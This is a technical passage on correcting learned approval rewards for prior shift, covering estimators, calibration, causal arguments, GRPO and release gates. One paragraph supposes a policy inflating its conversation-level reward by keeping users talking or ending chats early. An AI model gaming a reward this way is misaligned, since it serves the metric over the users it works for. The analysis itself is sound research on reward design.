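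The equations can even give impossible class shares. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) describe a classifier that normally flags 80 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other, but flags every item in a new sample. The equations then put the two classes at 4/3 and −1/3 of the total. To avoid this, they consider only shares between 0 and 100 per cent and choose those that make the observed decisions most probable. In this example, the first class gets 100 per cent.

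Yes-or-no decisions also discard information, because scores of 51 and 99 per cent both count as a flag. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that the method is roughly equivalent to maximising the likelihood, as EM does, after a very coarse calibration. They attribute its larger errors to this loss of detail.

### Why calibration matters

EM averages predicted probabilities, so it relies on them being accurate, but modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are all twice what they should be. Before the epidemic, it gives people with a cough a 31 per cent chance of being ill instead of 40 per cent, and people without a cough 0.5 per cent instead of 6.7 per cent.

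The confusion-matrix method still estimates that 60 per cent of people are ill, because the classifier flags the same people. EM estimates 9.8 per cent, and a correction based on that figure would lower everyone's predicted risk during an epidemic.

Much of the error comes from the old share that EM starts with. Before the epidemic, 20 per cent of people were ill but the classifier's average prediction was 12.6 per cent, and EM treats this gap as a real decline. Alexandari and colleagues recommend using the average prediction on old data as the old share, instead of counting labels. EM then estimates the new share at 43 per cent, which is still too low, but the constant it implies is 1.65, close to the correct 1.79. Alexandari and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the old share only when that share is set this way.

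A better remedy is to calibrate the classifier first, using labelled data from the old period. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, which would repair this example completely. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant to the score for each class, so it can fix predictions that are systematically too high or too low.

Alexandari and colleagues tested the estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, after making the class shares very uneven. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old shares, multiplied by 1,000. Both confusion-matrix methods used predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. The regularised version penalises large shifts, which makes the estimate more stable.

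| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix | Regularised confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

EM went from by far the worst method without calibration to by far the best with bias correction. Temperature scaling alone hardly helped, probably because it left the average predictions wrong.

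Calibration also improved the corrected predictions. On a set of eye images, the researchers raised the share of healthy eyes from 73 to 90 per cent. Correcting with EM then improved accuracy by 1.6 points without calibration and by 3.7 points with bias-corrected calibration. When they lowered the share to 50 per cent instead, the gains were 2.2 and 4.6 points. With the same amount of data, the estimated ratios in this second test were about equally accurate with and without calibration, so the extra gain must have come from better probabilities for individual images.

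### Priors that keep moving

These methods treat the class shares in a batch of new items as constant. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that most of them do not handle a prior that changes continuously as data arrive.

The obvious solution is to repeat the estimate on the most recent items, but it is hard to choose how many. In the cough example, an estimate from the latest 1,000 people has a standard error of about 3 points, and one from the latest 10,000 has a standard error of 1 point. But if the true share is rising by 1 point per 1,000 people, the estimate from the larger sample lags by an average of 5 points, and the one from the smaller sample by half a point.

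Theoretical work measures how much the prior moves by adding up the changes in class shares from each round to the next. Call the total V. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) presents an algorithm whose guaranteed performance depends directly on V. *Online Label Shift* (2023) proves a limit on any algorithm that estimates the shares. Over T rounds, its total excess loss, compared with knowing the true shares, must in the worst case grow at least as fast as the larger of

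T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) and √T.

If the prior moves at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, so the average excess loss per round never shrinks to zero. If the prior moves eight times more slowly, the bound only halves. The bound covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the shares, and ordinary drift may be easier to follow. The same work studies the case where labels arrive after each prediction, as approval labels do.

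*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) extends EM in two ways. The batch version adds imaginary cases to each class, which steadies the estimate when some classes are rare, and keeps adjusting their number. The online version updates the estimate after every item, with a setting that controls the size of the updates. Larger updates follow a change faster but are less accurate because they let errors build up.

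They tested these methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In one test, the rarest class was about a tenth as common as the most common class in the training data, and about a fiftieth as common in the new data. The order of the classes from most to least common also differed between the two datasets. The middle column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated class shares.

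| Method | Error in the shares | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.190 | 63.4% |
| Confusion matrix | 0.145 | 63.3% |
| Regularised confusion matrix | 0.740 | 57.6% |
| Hu and Barria, batch | 0.079 | 63.3% |
| Hu and Barria, online | 0.108 | 63.1% |

The online version gave a worse estimate than the batch version, as expected for a method that processes one item at a time. But better estimates did not produce better predictions in this test, since EM had more than twice the estimation error of the batch version and slightly higher accuracy. The regularised confusion-matrix method did well in the CIFAR-10 tests and badly in this one, so the ranking of the methods depends on the data and the kind of shift. The new data had fixed class shares, so the test measures how well the online version finds a new prior but doesn't measure how well it follows a changing one.

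*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a method that first counts the classes among the items the classifier is most confident about. It then works through the rest in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the count so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. The updates are incremental only within a single batch and do not follow changes over time; the researchers leave data streams to future work.

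On CIFAR-10 with very uneven shares and 2,500 labelled images for calibration, the new method had a squared error of 2.07 on the same scale as before, compared with 3.16 for EM and 4.66 for the regularised confusion matrix. All three used bias-corrected calibration. Without calibration, the regularised confusion matrix had the lowest error, at 5.27, and the other two had errors above 12. Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Alexandari and colleagues about how to estimate the old share. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, counting labels worked better than averaging predictions when the classifier was uncalibrated.

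They are more sceptical about the correction. When the shift was extreme, correction slightly raised accuracy but substantially lowered the average share of each class that the classifier recognised. A corrected classifier rarely predicts a class that has become rare, so it misses more of the few cases that remain. Under milder shifts, the change in accuracy was not significant. Alexandari and colleagues found gains of about 2 points under a moderate shift on the same collection of photographs, but they measured only accuracy.

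### Conditions for the correction

Whether approval labels meet the conditions is a separate question, but for any classifier the correction depends on four things:

- The items within each class keep the same distribution.
- No new kinds of item appear. The classifier has no sound basis for scoring a symptom it never met in training, and adding a constant does not supply one. Each class must also have appeared in the training data, since the formula divides by its old share.
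- The predicted probabilities are adequately calibrated, even if the new share is known. For the overconfident classifier above, adding the correct 1.79 gives probabilities of 73 and 3 per cent instead of 80 and 30.
- If the new share is unknown, the classifier separates the classes well enough to estimate it, and there are enough new items.

Data without labels often can't show whether the distributions within the classes have stayed the same. Suppose a clinic knows only that the share of people with a cough has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. At least three explanations fit:

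| What happened | Share of people who are ill | Chance that a person with a cough is ill |
|---|---|---|
| More people caught the disease (prior shift) | 60% | 80% |
| More people with coughs came to the clinic, and a cough is as informative as before (covariate shift) | 27% | 40% |
| A cold made more healthy people cough, and the disease did not spread | 20% | 27% |

EM and the confusion-matrix method both give 60 per cent in all three cases, because the data they receive are the same in each. With several symptoms, the clinic could rule out some explanations, since prior shift allows only mixtures of the old patterns for ill and healthy people. With only one, it has to diagnose some patients to do so. Fifty diagnoses among people with a cough would easily distinguish a rate of 80 per cent from one of 40, but distinguishing 40 per cent from 27 would take more.

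## Does approval satisfy the prior-shift assumption?

Approval labels generally do not satisfy the assumption. Prior-shift correction is exact only if the distributions of approved and disapproved answers each stay the same when the approval rate changes. When a model's answers improve or its users become harder to please, the mix of approved answers usually changes along with the approval rate.

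### The argument from cause and effect

The case against using the correction on approval has three premises:

1. The correction requires the distribution of items within each class to stay the same.
2. When one thing causes another, the process that turns the cause into the effect does not usually depend on how common each cause is.
3. A response causes its approval, and the approval does not cause the response.

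If the model starts to write different responses, we should therefore expect each response to keep its probability of approval, but we have no reason to expect the distribution of approved responses to stay the same.

The second premise comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). In one of its examples, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, so a classifier that reads digits infers the cause from the effect. If people start to write more 7s, each 7 should look much as it did before, so prior shift is plausible. The same is true when a classifier infers a disease from its symptoms. A reward model instead predicts the effect, the user's verdict, from its cause, the response. In this direction, a change in the inputs is covariate shift.

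Schölkopf and colleagues also consider the situation of a company that knows only that its approval rate has changed. They write that when the label is an effect and its frequency changes, the assumption needed to update the classifier is "not clear". The company must first find out whether the causes changed or the process that produces the label from them did. They sketch ways to do this using only the distribution of the effect, but these require an effect measured on a continuous scale. Thumbs ratings have only two values, so their distribution is just the approval rate.

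The paper assumes this premise without proving it. The premise implies that extra unlabelled inputs should improve a model that predicts causes from effects, but not one that predicts effects from causes. When Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed published regression experiments, unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven data sets where the label plausibly caused some of the inputs (p = 0.016). In nine data sets where the inputs caused the label, unlabelled data did not significantly reduce the error (p = 0.65). This support is modest, because the samples are small and the researchers sorted the data sets by their own judgment. If the premise is right, even a huge number of unrated replies contains no information about a change in users' standards.

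Training on approval also complicates the assumption, because the policy learns from earlier verdicts. A change in the judges in one round affects the responses in the next, so judges and responses can change together. Prior shift holds only if these changes leave the distribution of responses given each verdict the same.

### What prior shift would require

Item z makes up a share q(z) · η(z)/b of the approved items and q(z) · (1 − η(z))/(1 − b) of the disapproved ones. The prior-shift assumption requires both shares to stay constant for every item.

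Suppose first that only the items change, and that the approval rate moves from b_0 to b_1. Prior shift requires each item's share of approved traffic and its share of disapproved traffic to stay constant. If some users approve of an item and others reject it, the first share stays constant only if the item's traffic changes by a factor of b_1/b_0, and the second only if it changes by a factor of (1 − b_1)/(1 − b_0). These factors are equal only if the approval rate has not moved. Better answers can therefore count as prior shift only if every verdict is certain, meaning that users always approve or never approve each item. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) give an example of such a case in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, where the two classes have no values in common.

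Now suppose that only the judges change. Prior shift would then require every item's approval probability η to change by the factor b_1/b_0, and its disapproval probability by (1 − b_1)/(1 − b_0). The two probabilities must still add up to 1, which is possible for only one value of η, so all items would need the same approval probability and the labels would be useless for training.

Prior shift is possible if the items and the judges change together. But when the approval rate rises under prior shift, the model gives more of the answers that users like, and users also become more lenient towards every answer. If users' standards rise with quality, they instead become stricter as the answers improve. On Chatbot Arena, better models lowered the rate of "both are bad" votes, while Chen and colleagues found that verdicts on unchanged pairs became harsher. Under prior shift, both changes would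 have moved the rate in the same direction.

### Three failures in the two-answer example

In the earlier example, users approve of answer A 80 per cent of the time and of answer B 40 per cent of the time. The model gives each answer half the time, so the approval rate is 60 per cent. Answer A makes up two-thirds of the approved replies and one-quarter of the disapproved ones. Methods that estimate the new approval rate without labels treat the new replies as a mixture of these two groups. If A's new share is s, they look for the b that solves

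(2/3) · b + (1/4) · (1 − b) = s.

Suppose the answers improve because A's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, while the judges stay the same. True approval rises to 64 per cent, but the equation gives 84 per cent. The correction then raises A's predicted approval from 80 to 93 per cent and B's from 40 to 70 per cent, although the old predictions were still exactly right.

**Retraining on approved answers.** If the company trains the next policy to reproduce only the approved answers, A's share becomes two-thirds, which is its share of the old approved group. The equation then gives an approval rate of 100 per cent, but the true rate is 66.7 per cent. The correction adds an infinite constant to the log-odds and every score becomes 1, so the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from bad. The same would happen with any number of possible answers to the prompt, because this kind of training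 copies the approved group. With many prompts the match is less exact, since training does not change how often users ask each question.

Suppose instead that the judges' standard rises enough to lower the log-odds of approval for every answer by 1. Approval falls to 59.5 per cent for A, 19.7 per cent for B and 39.6 per cent overall. The model still gives each answer half the time, so the estimate stays at 60 per cent and the company makes no correction.

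Estimation without labels therefore overreacts to an improvement in the answers and misses a change in the judges.

### The size of the overreaction

When A's share rose by 10 points, true approval rose by 4 points and the estimate by 24, which is six times as much. The factor of six is a case of a general rule. Suppose that the reward model's predictions are accurate for every item, and that the company uses the version of the confusion-matrix method that averages predicted probabilities. Before the change, the average prediction is b + Var(η)/b for approved items and b − Var(η)/(1 − b) for disapproved ones. The difference between them is Var(η)/[b(1 − b)], and the method divides by this difference. If a change in the items moves the true rate by Δ, the estimate therefore moves by

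Δ · b(1 − b)/Var(η).

In the example, b(1 − b) is 0.24 and Var(η) is 0.04, which gives the factor of six. The numerator is the variance of the labels, which exceeds Var(η) unless every verdict is certain, so the estimate nearly always moves too far. If approval averages 60 per cent and its standard deviation between items is only 10 points, a 1-point improvement looks like a 24-point improvement. The error is largest when users disagree about most answers, as they often do in matters of taste.

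### The same failures in product reviews

González and colleagues tested these estimators on Amazon reviews, which they classed as positive or negative by star rating. In one test, they trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and applied it to reviews of books, with half of the reviews positive in both. EM's estimate of the share of positive reviews was off by 20 points on average, compared with 6.5 points for the mean of the classifier's original predictions.

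Sampling positive and negative reviews at different rates, which creates a true prior shift, reversed the ranking. When the share of positive reviews changed by 50 points, EM missed by about 2 to 3 points and simple averaging by 16. When the products and the share of positive reviews both changed, EM usually did better than averaging. A method that works well for one kind of shift can therefore work poorly for another.

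González and colleagues also changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive, which closely resembles a change in the acceptance standard. Every method's error grew as the two thresholds moved further apart. González and colleagues knew of no estimator designed for concept shift and argue that a model can learn such a change only through later training, possibly on new labels.

### Using the observed approval rate

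A company that collects ratings can count approvals and put the observed rate into the correction formula, instead of estimating the new rate from the items. This avoids the largest errors, but the formula still relies on the prior-shift assumption.

In the example with the higher standard, the observed rate is 39.6 per cent. The formula gives a constant of

ln(0.396/0.604) − ln(0.6/0.4) = −0.83,

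although every answer's log-odds fell by 1. After the correction, the average prediction is 43.1 per cent, which is still too high. The reason is that under prior shift, a fall in approval to 39.6 per cent would also reduce A's share of the replies to 41.5 per cent. The corrected predictions would have the right average for that mix, but A still makes up half of the replies.

The table compares the constants in several cases. In the last row, A's share rises to 60 per cent while the standard rises by 0.2.

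| Change | Observed approval | Constant from the estimate without labels | Constant from the observed rate | Correct constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share rises to 60% | 64.0% | +1.25 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Retraining on approved answers only | 66.7% | Infinite | +0.29 | 0 |
| Standard rises by 1 | 39.6% | 0 | −0.83 | −1 |
| A's share rises to 60% and standard rises by 0.2 | 60.1% | +1.25 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

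With the observed rate, the formula comes fairly close when only the standard has changed. When only the answers have improved, it makes an accurate reward model overestimate approval, with an average prediction of 67.2 per cent when the true rate is 64 per cent. When the two changes cancel, the formula makes no correction, even though users have become stricter about every answer. To find the correct constants in the last column, the company would have to match the average prediction on current items to the observed rate.

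### Cases where the assumption fits

Prior shift occurs in approval data when a company samples items by their labels, as Meta probably did when it added extra hearts to its training data. The correction is then exact, and the company already knows the approval rates before and after sampling.

A change in who leaves ratings can have the same effect. If dissatisfied users become less likely to rate, by the same proportion for every item, the distribution of replies within the approved ratings stays the same, as does the distribution within the disapproved ratings. In the earlier example of the hidden thumbs-down button, the formula therefore gives exactly the right constant for predicting the new ratings. But users' opinions have not changed, so the company would be adjusting its reward only because the page design changed.

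The causal direction also reverses when a company infers satisfaction from users' next messages. Satisfied users are more likely to say thanks, so satisfaction helps cause the message. Suppose 30 per cent of satisfied users and 5 per cent of dissatisfied users thank the assistant. If 22.5 per cent of the next messages contain thanks, the confusion-matrix method estimates that (0.225 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 70 per cent, of users are satisfied.

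Prior-shift correction works only while satisfied and dissatisfied users each keep writing the same kinds of messages. When an assistant asks fewer questions, for example, users have more chances to say thanks. If the share of satisfied users who say thanks rises from 30 to 35 per cent while true satisfaction stays at 60 per cent, the correction gives an estimate of 72 per cent. This is a real risk, because Meta's policies trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

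A model could also predict satisfaction from both the response, which helps cause it, and the user's next message, which is partly an effect of it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies prediction from causes and effects together. Its method allows the causes to change between periods, but the effects must not change as a direct result of the new period. A new version of the assistant would break this condition if it changed how equally satisfied people reply.

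### Weaker assumptions

Several weaker assumptions allow both the items and the labels to shift. One of these, factorizable joint shift, is a prior shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. The theory had mostly covered categorical labels, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends it to labels of any kind, including numerical scores. For approval, the assumption allows the mix of items to change in any way and the log-odds of approval to change by the same constant for every item.

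A higher standard can fit this description. In the example, a prior shift would first lower approval to 35.6 per cent and A's share to 39.8 per cent. A covariate shift would then return A's share to half and raise approval to the correct rate of 39.6 per cent.

However, Tasche notes that unlabelled items do not determine a factorizable joint shift. If A's share rises to 60 per cent, the constant added to the log-odds could be 0, −0.2 or +1.25, and the replies would be the same in each case. The observed approval rate identifies the correct constant, because each one gives a different average prediction for the current items. The assumption still requires users' standards to rise equally for all replies, so it would fail if users became stricter about code but not about casual conversation.

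Sparse joint shift allows the labels and a few features of the items to shift together. The remaining features must keep the same distribution among items with the same label and the same values of those few features. If the shifting feature is what people use the assistant for, approved role-play replies and approved answers about code would each need to keep their own distribution. Sparse joint shift could account for a change in the mix of uses, or a new pop-up that prompts dissatisfied users to rate images. It would not account for better answers within a use, because the causal argument applies there too.

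Generalised label shift requires only that some summary of each item keep the same distribution within each class. A reward model could in principle learn such a summary and use nothing else, but no useful one exists in the two-answer example. If a summary distinguishes A from B, its distribution among approved replies changes when A becomes more common, and a summary that doesn't distinguish them can't predict approval.

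*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a related idea. It adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training by learning features that look alike for old and new responses. The paper reports faster training and policies with higher true reward. This could help when the new responses differ mainly in style. If the new responses are better, however, matching the features could hide part of the improvement.

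### Corrections for AI judges and reward models

A short literature search in December 2026 found no paper that applies prior-shift correction directly to a learned reward, though it may have missed some. The closest work is about AI models that grade other models' answers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the confusion-matrix method to estimate how often a model is right. The method measures the AI judge's error rates on answers labelled by people and assumes that the same rates apply to new answers. In a simulation built on this assumption, the estimate stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the labelled and new answers, while the other estimators compared were biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found almost no bias in the confusion-matrix method under such a shift. That paper's own method,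 which converts the judge's scores into calibrated values, was off by up to 0.14.

The assumption is more plausible for correctness than for approval, since an answer is right or wrong before anyone judges it. But it can still fail when the answers come from different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from a standard test. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One AI judge accepted Gemma's correct answers only 9 points more often than its incorrect ones, while the difference for Qwen was 38 points. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the same error rates, Gemma came out 33 points behind Qwen with this judge and 22 points behind with a second judge. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

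A retrained policy is also a different model, with its own style and mistakes, so a reward model's error rates on the old policy's answers may not apply to the new one's. Using separate labels for each model helped in Fiedler's test but did not fully solve the problem. The most reliable method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap.

Research on reward models more often treats the problem as covariate shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old responses that the new policy is more likely to write than the old one was. If A's share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, each old label for A counts 1.2 times and each old label for B counts 0.8 times. The weighted approval rate is then 64 per cent, which is correct. The method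 improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it requires knowing how likely the old policy was to write each response, and the old labels still reflect the old judges' standard.

### Telling the shifts apart

Each kind of shift leaves a different pattern in labelled data. The table shows the two-answer example after the answers improve, after the standard rises, and after a true prior shift to 64 per cent.

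| | A's share of all replies | A's share of approved replies | A's share of disapproved replies | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.0% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| Better answers | 60.0% | 75.0% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| Higher standard | 50.0% | 75.1% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 19.7% |
| Prior shift | 51.7% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 82.6% | 44.1% |

Comparing old and new approved replies tests the prior-shift assumption directly. In the example, about 460 approved replies from each period would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in A's share from 66.7 to 75 per cent. With real text, a company could train one classifier to distinguish old from new approved replies, and another to do the same for disapproved replies. Under prior shift, neither classifier should do better than chance. This comparison can't distinguish better answers from a higher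 standard, because both change the approved replies in almost the same way. To distinguish them, the company has to compare how often users approve the same answers in both periods.

Some tests for prior shift need no new labels. For example, if three kinds of reply make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of approved replies and 20, 30 and 50 per cent of disapproved ones, the second kind has the same share in both groups. It must therefore stay at 30 per cent of all replies under any prior shift, and a fall to 20 per cent would rule prior shift out. Tasche describes a more general test. Each round of EM either narrows the gap between the predicted and observed mix of replies or leaves it unchanged, but some gap may remain however long the algorithm runs. A gap too large to be chance suggests that no prior shift could have produced the new replies. A small gap is only weak evidence of prior shift,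 because there would also be no gap if users raised their standard while the replies stayed the same.

Labelled tests can also mislead if they group items too coarsely. Tasche's *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that a covariate shift may not look like one when the analysis uses less information about each item. Suppose users approve of 90 per cent of clear worked answers and 50 per cent of muddled ones. If the answers get worse, and the share of clear ones falls from 75 to 25 per cent, approval of worked answers as a group falls from 80 to 60 per cent. A company that tracks only the group would wrongly conclude that its users had become stricter.

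Comparing error rates has a similar weakness. Fiedler recommends checking whether a judge separates correct from incorrect answers equally well for two models before applying the same correction to both. On mathematics questions, where the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, this check showed no significant difference in how well the judge did so. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. A better safeguard is to label some of the new policy's answers and test the predictions on them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes such a test and applies its calibration to a new policy only if the policy passes.

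Researchers can also have people repeat the same kind of judgment over time. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches of work, to check whether labellers' criteria were gradually changing. The labellers preferred the model's summaries at about the same rate over time. This is good evidence that their relative preferences were stable, but not that their acceptance standard was. On Chatbot Arena, the acceptance standard rose while preferences between the models hardly changed.

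## When a reward needs the right level and when the right order is enough

Suppose users become stricter, and the log-odds of approval fall by 1 for every answer. A reward model trained before this change then overestimates approval but still ranks the answers correctly. Some uses of a reward need only the ranking, but others also need the level, meaning the approval probability itself.

### Constants that cancel

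Add to the reward an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. The average reward for that prompt becomes

Σ π(a|x) · [r(x, a) + c(x)] = Σ π(a|x) · r(x, a) + c(x),

because the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't contain the reward, so the whole objective rises by c(x) for every policy. The policy that was best before is therefore still the best. Rafailov and colleagues state this result for the usual KL penalty, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves it for a wider family of penalties.

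Prior-shift correction adds the same constant to every item's log-odds. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, the correction doesn't change the best policy, even if the constant is wrong.

The proof assumes that the policy can't influence how many times it receives the constant. In a conversation it can, because a reply affects whether the user writes again. A policy trained on the total reward for the conversation can therefore increase that total by keeping the user talking if every turn adds 1, or by ending the conversation early if every turn subtracts 1.

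Some training methods remove such constants explicitly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Adding c(x) to every reward raises the mean by c(x) too, so the advantages don't change. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also makes no difference.

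El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, studied yes-or-no rewards that are sometimes wrong. The standard correction subtracts one constant from each reward and divides by another, but GRPO cancels both steps. On a test of school mathematics, a small model reached 75.7 per cent accuracy with noisy rewards, 75.4 per cent with the correction, and 78.4 per cent with error-free rewards. Accuracy rose to 77.9 per cent when they also replaced the standard deviation in GRPO's formula with an estimate of the value it would have with error-free rewards.

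### The scale of the reward

A constant added to the log-odds cancels out of the differences in reward between answers only if the reward is on the log-odds scale. Many training loops instead use the approval probability, or the yes-or-no labels, whose average is that probability. The same constant then changes these differences.

The logarithm of the probability, ln p, is a third choice. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show that it is the right reward if the aim is to sample from the reference policy's responses given that they are good.

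The table compares the three rewards when users become so much stricter that every answer's log-odds fall by 2. The last three columns give the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the better answer against the worse one. The penalty weight β is 1 for the two logarithmic rewards and 0.2 for the probability.

| Approval before | Approval after | Log-odds reward | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
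|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 72% and 35% | 4.75, no change | 1.2, then 2.1 | 2.1, then 6.3 |
| 80% and 40% | 35% and 8% | 6.0, no change | 2.0, then 4.2 | 7.4, then 3.8 |
| 40% and 10% | 8% and 1.5% | 6.0, no change | 4.0, then 5.6 | 4.5, then 1.4 |

When the reward is the probability, training with stricter users puts more weight on the difference between excellent and good answers and less on the difference between poor and bad ones. It still favors the better answer in each pair.

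With three answers, the shift can also change the direction of training for one of them. Suppose GRPO draws answers with approval probabilities of 95, 80 and 40 per cent. Their mean is 71.7 per cent, so the middle answer has a positive advantage and training makes it more likely. After the shift, the probabilities are 72, 35 and 8 per cent and their mean is 38.5 per cent, so the middle answer has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

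Rare signals are simpler. If satisfied users become half as likely to leave a heart, the probability of a heart halves for every response, and so do the gaps between responses. This is equivalent to doubling β, and GRPO cancels the scaling.

Log-odds have a drawback at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that people would prefer to a reference answer 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. With log-odds and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10, even though people would hardly notice the difference and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably. With ln p the factor is 1.01. A company that wants this kind of diminishing return has to know where on the scale its answers lie.

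Bradley–Terry rewards come from comparisons, so they have no fixed level. The researchers therefore subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt before taking the logarithm. For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses from the untrained policy and used the 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference reward.

### Showing a suggestion or staying silent

The level also matters when one option has a fixed reward. In the simplified version of Cursor's scheme, the rewards are 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence, so showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than silence only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. More generally, if the rewards are 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection, a suggestion with acceptance probability p has an expected reward of p − τ, so the threshold is τ. Adding 0.1 to the rewards for acceptance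 and rejection, but not silence, would lower the threshold to 15 per cent, while adding it to all three would leave the threshold at 25 per cent. Jackson and colleagues note that the real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the chance to show further ones elsewhere in the code.

The model they trained this way makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept a 28 per cent higher share of them. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions.

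Now suppose that programmers become stricter and the log-odds of acceptance fall by 1 for every suggestion. The example has three equally common kinds:

| Suggestion | Acceptance before | Acceptance after | Expected reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 36% | +0.11 |
| Middling | 40% | 20% | −0.05 |
| Weak | 20% | 8% | −0.17 |

The old policy still shows strong and middling suggestions, and programmers accept 28 per cent of them. A retrained policy shows only the strong ones. The threshold has risen from 25 to about 48 per cent, measured by the old predictions.

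Retraining therefore halves the number of suggestions and raises the acceptance rate by 29 per cent. Those two figures resemble Cursor's improvement, but here the number of accepted suggestions falls by 36 per cent compared with the old policy. A company that reports only the acceptance rate could conclude that its model had improved when in fact its users had become stricter.

Cursor gathers new labels every couple of hours, so its policy should adapt quickly when it shows too many suggestions. Showing too few is harder to correct. If programmers become more lenient, they may start accepting middling suggestions, but a policy that almost never shows those collects almost no evidence of the change.

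A separate filter has no such feedback unless its owners retrain it. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter that GitHub Copilot used in 2022. It computed a score from 11 features and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. They guess that the score predicted acceptance. If so, the filter would have shown too many or too few suggestions after users' standards shifted, even if it ranked them perfectly.

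### Release gates

Han and colleagues propose using their heart predictor to screen models before launch. A candidate model would answer a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the company would block it if its average predicted heart rate were lower than the current model's. They would combine this with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because the predictor mainly measures positive tone.

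The evidence for the gate is the correlation of 0.95 between predicted and live changes in hearts. With only ten model versions, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, if we treat the versions as independent. A correlation doesn't depend on the level of the predictions, so it would still be 0.95 if we divided them all by 22 to bring the baseline policy's average down to its live rate. The correlation is therefore good evidence for comparing two candidates with the same predictor, but not for a rule such as "release any model that scores above 2 per cent".

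Even a comparison can go wrong after a shift, because the shift can change which candidate has the higher average probability of approval. Suppose users would approve of candidate X half the time on every prompt, and of candidate Y 90 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 5 per cent of the time on the rest. X wins by 50 per cent to 47.5. If all the log-odds fall by 2, Y wins by 28 per cent to 12, because it still does well on half the prompts. A predictor from before the shift would still choose X. Comparing average log-odds would not fix this, because it would choose X both before and after the shift.

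When the company retrains the predictor, the quality needed to meet a fixed bar changes. In the threshold model with σ = 1, where approval depends on the gap between an answer's quality and the users' standard, a bar of 60 per cent requires a quality of 0.25 when the standard is 0. If the standard rises to 0.5 and the predictor learns from new labels, the same bar requires a quality of 0.75.

### Adding approval to a safety reward

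Companies often combine several rewards in a weighted sum. Adding a constant to one reward for every response to a prompt still cancels out when those responses are compared, but changing the gaps between the responses' scores on that reward alters its trade-off with the others.

Suppose users approve of answer P 95 per cent of the time and answer Q 80 per cent, and Q's safety reward is higher by 0.2. If the total reward is the approval probability plus the safety reward, Q leads by 0.05. Then users become stricter, and both answers' log-odds of approval fall by 2. P's lead in approval probability grows from 0.15 to 0.37, so P now leads in total reward by 0.17. Training starts to favour the less safe answer although nobody has changed the weights, the safety model or the answers. If the total used the log-odds of approval instead, the approval gap between P and Q would stay at 1.56, and the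 company could choose the weight on approval once.

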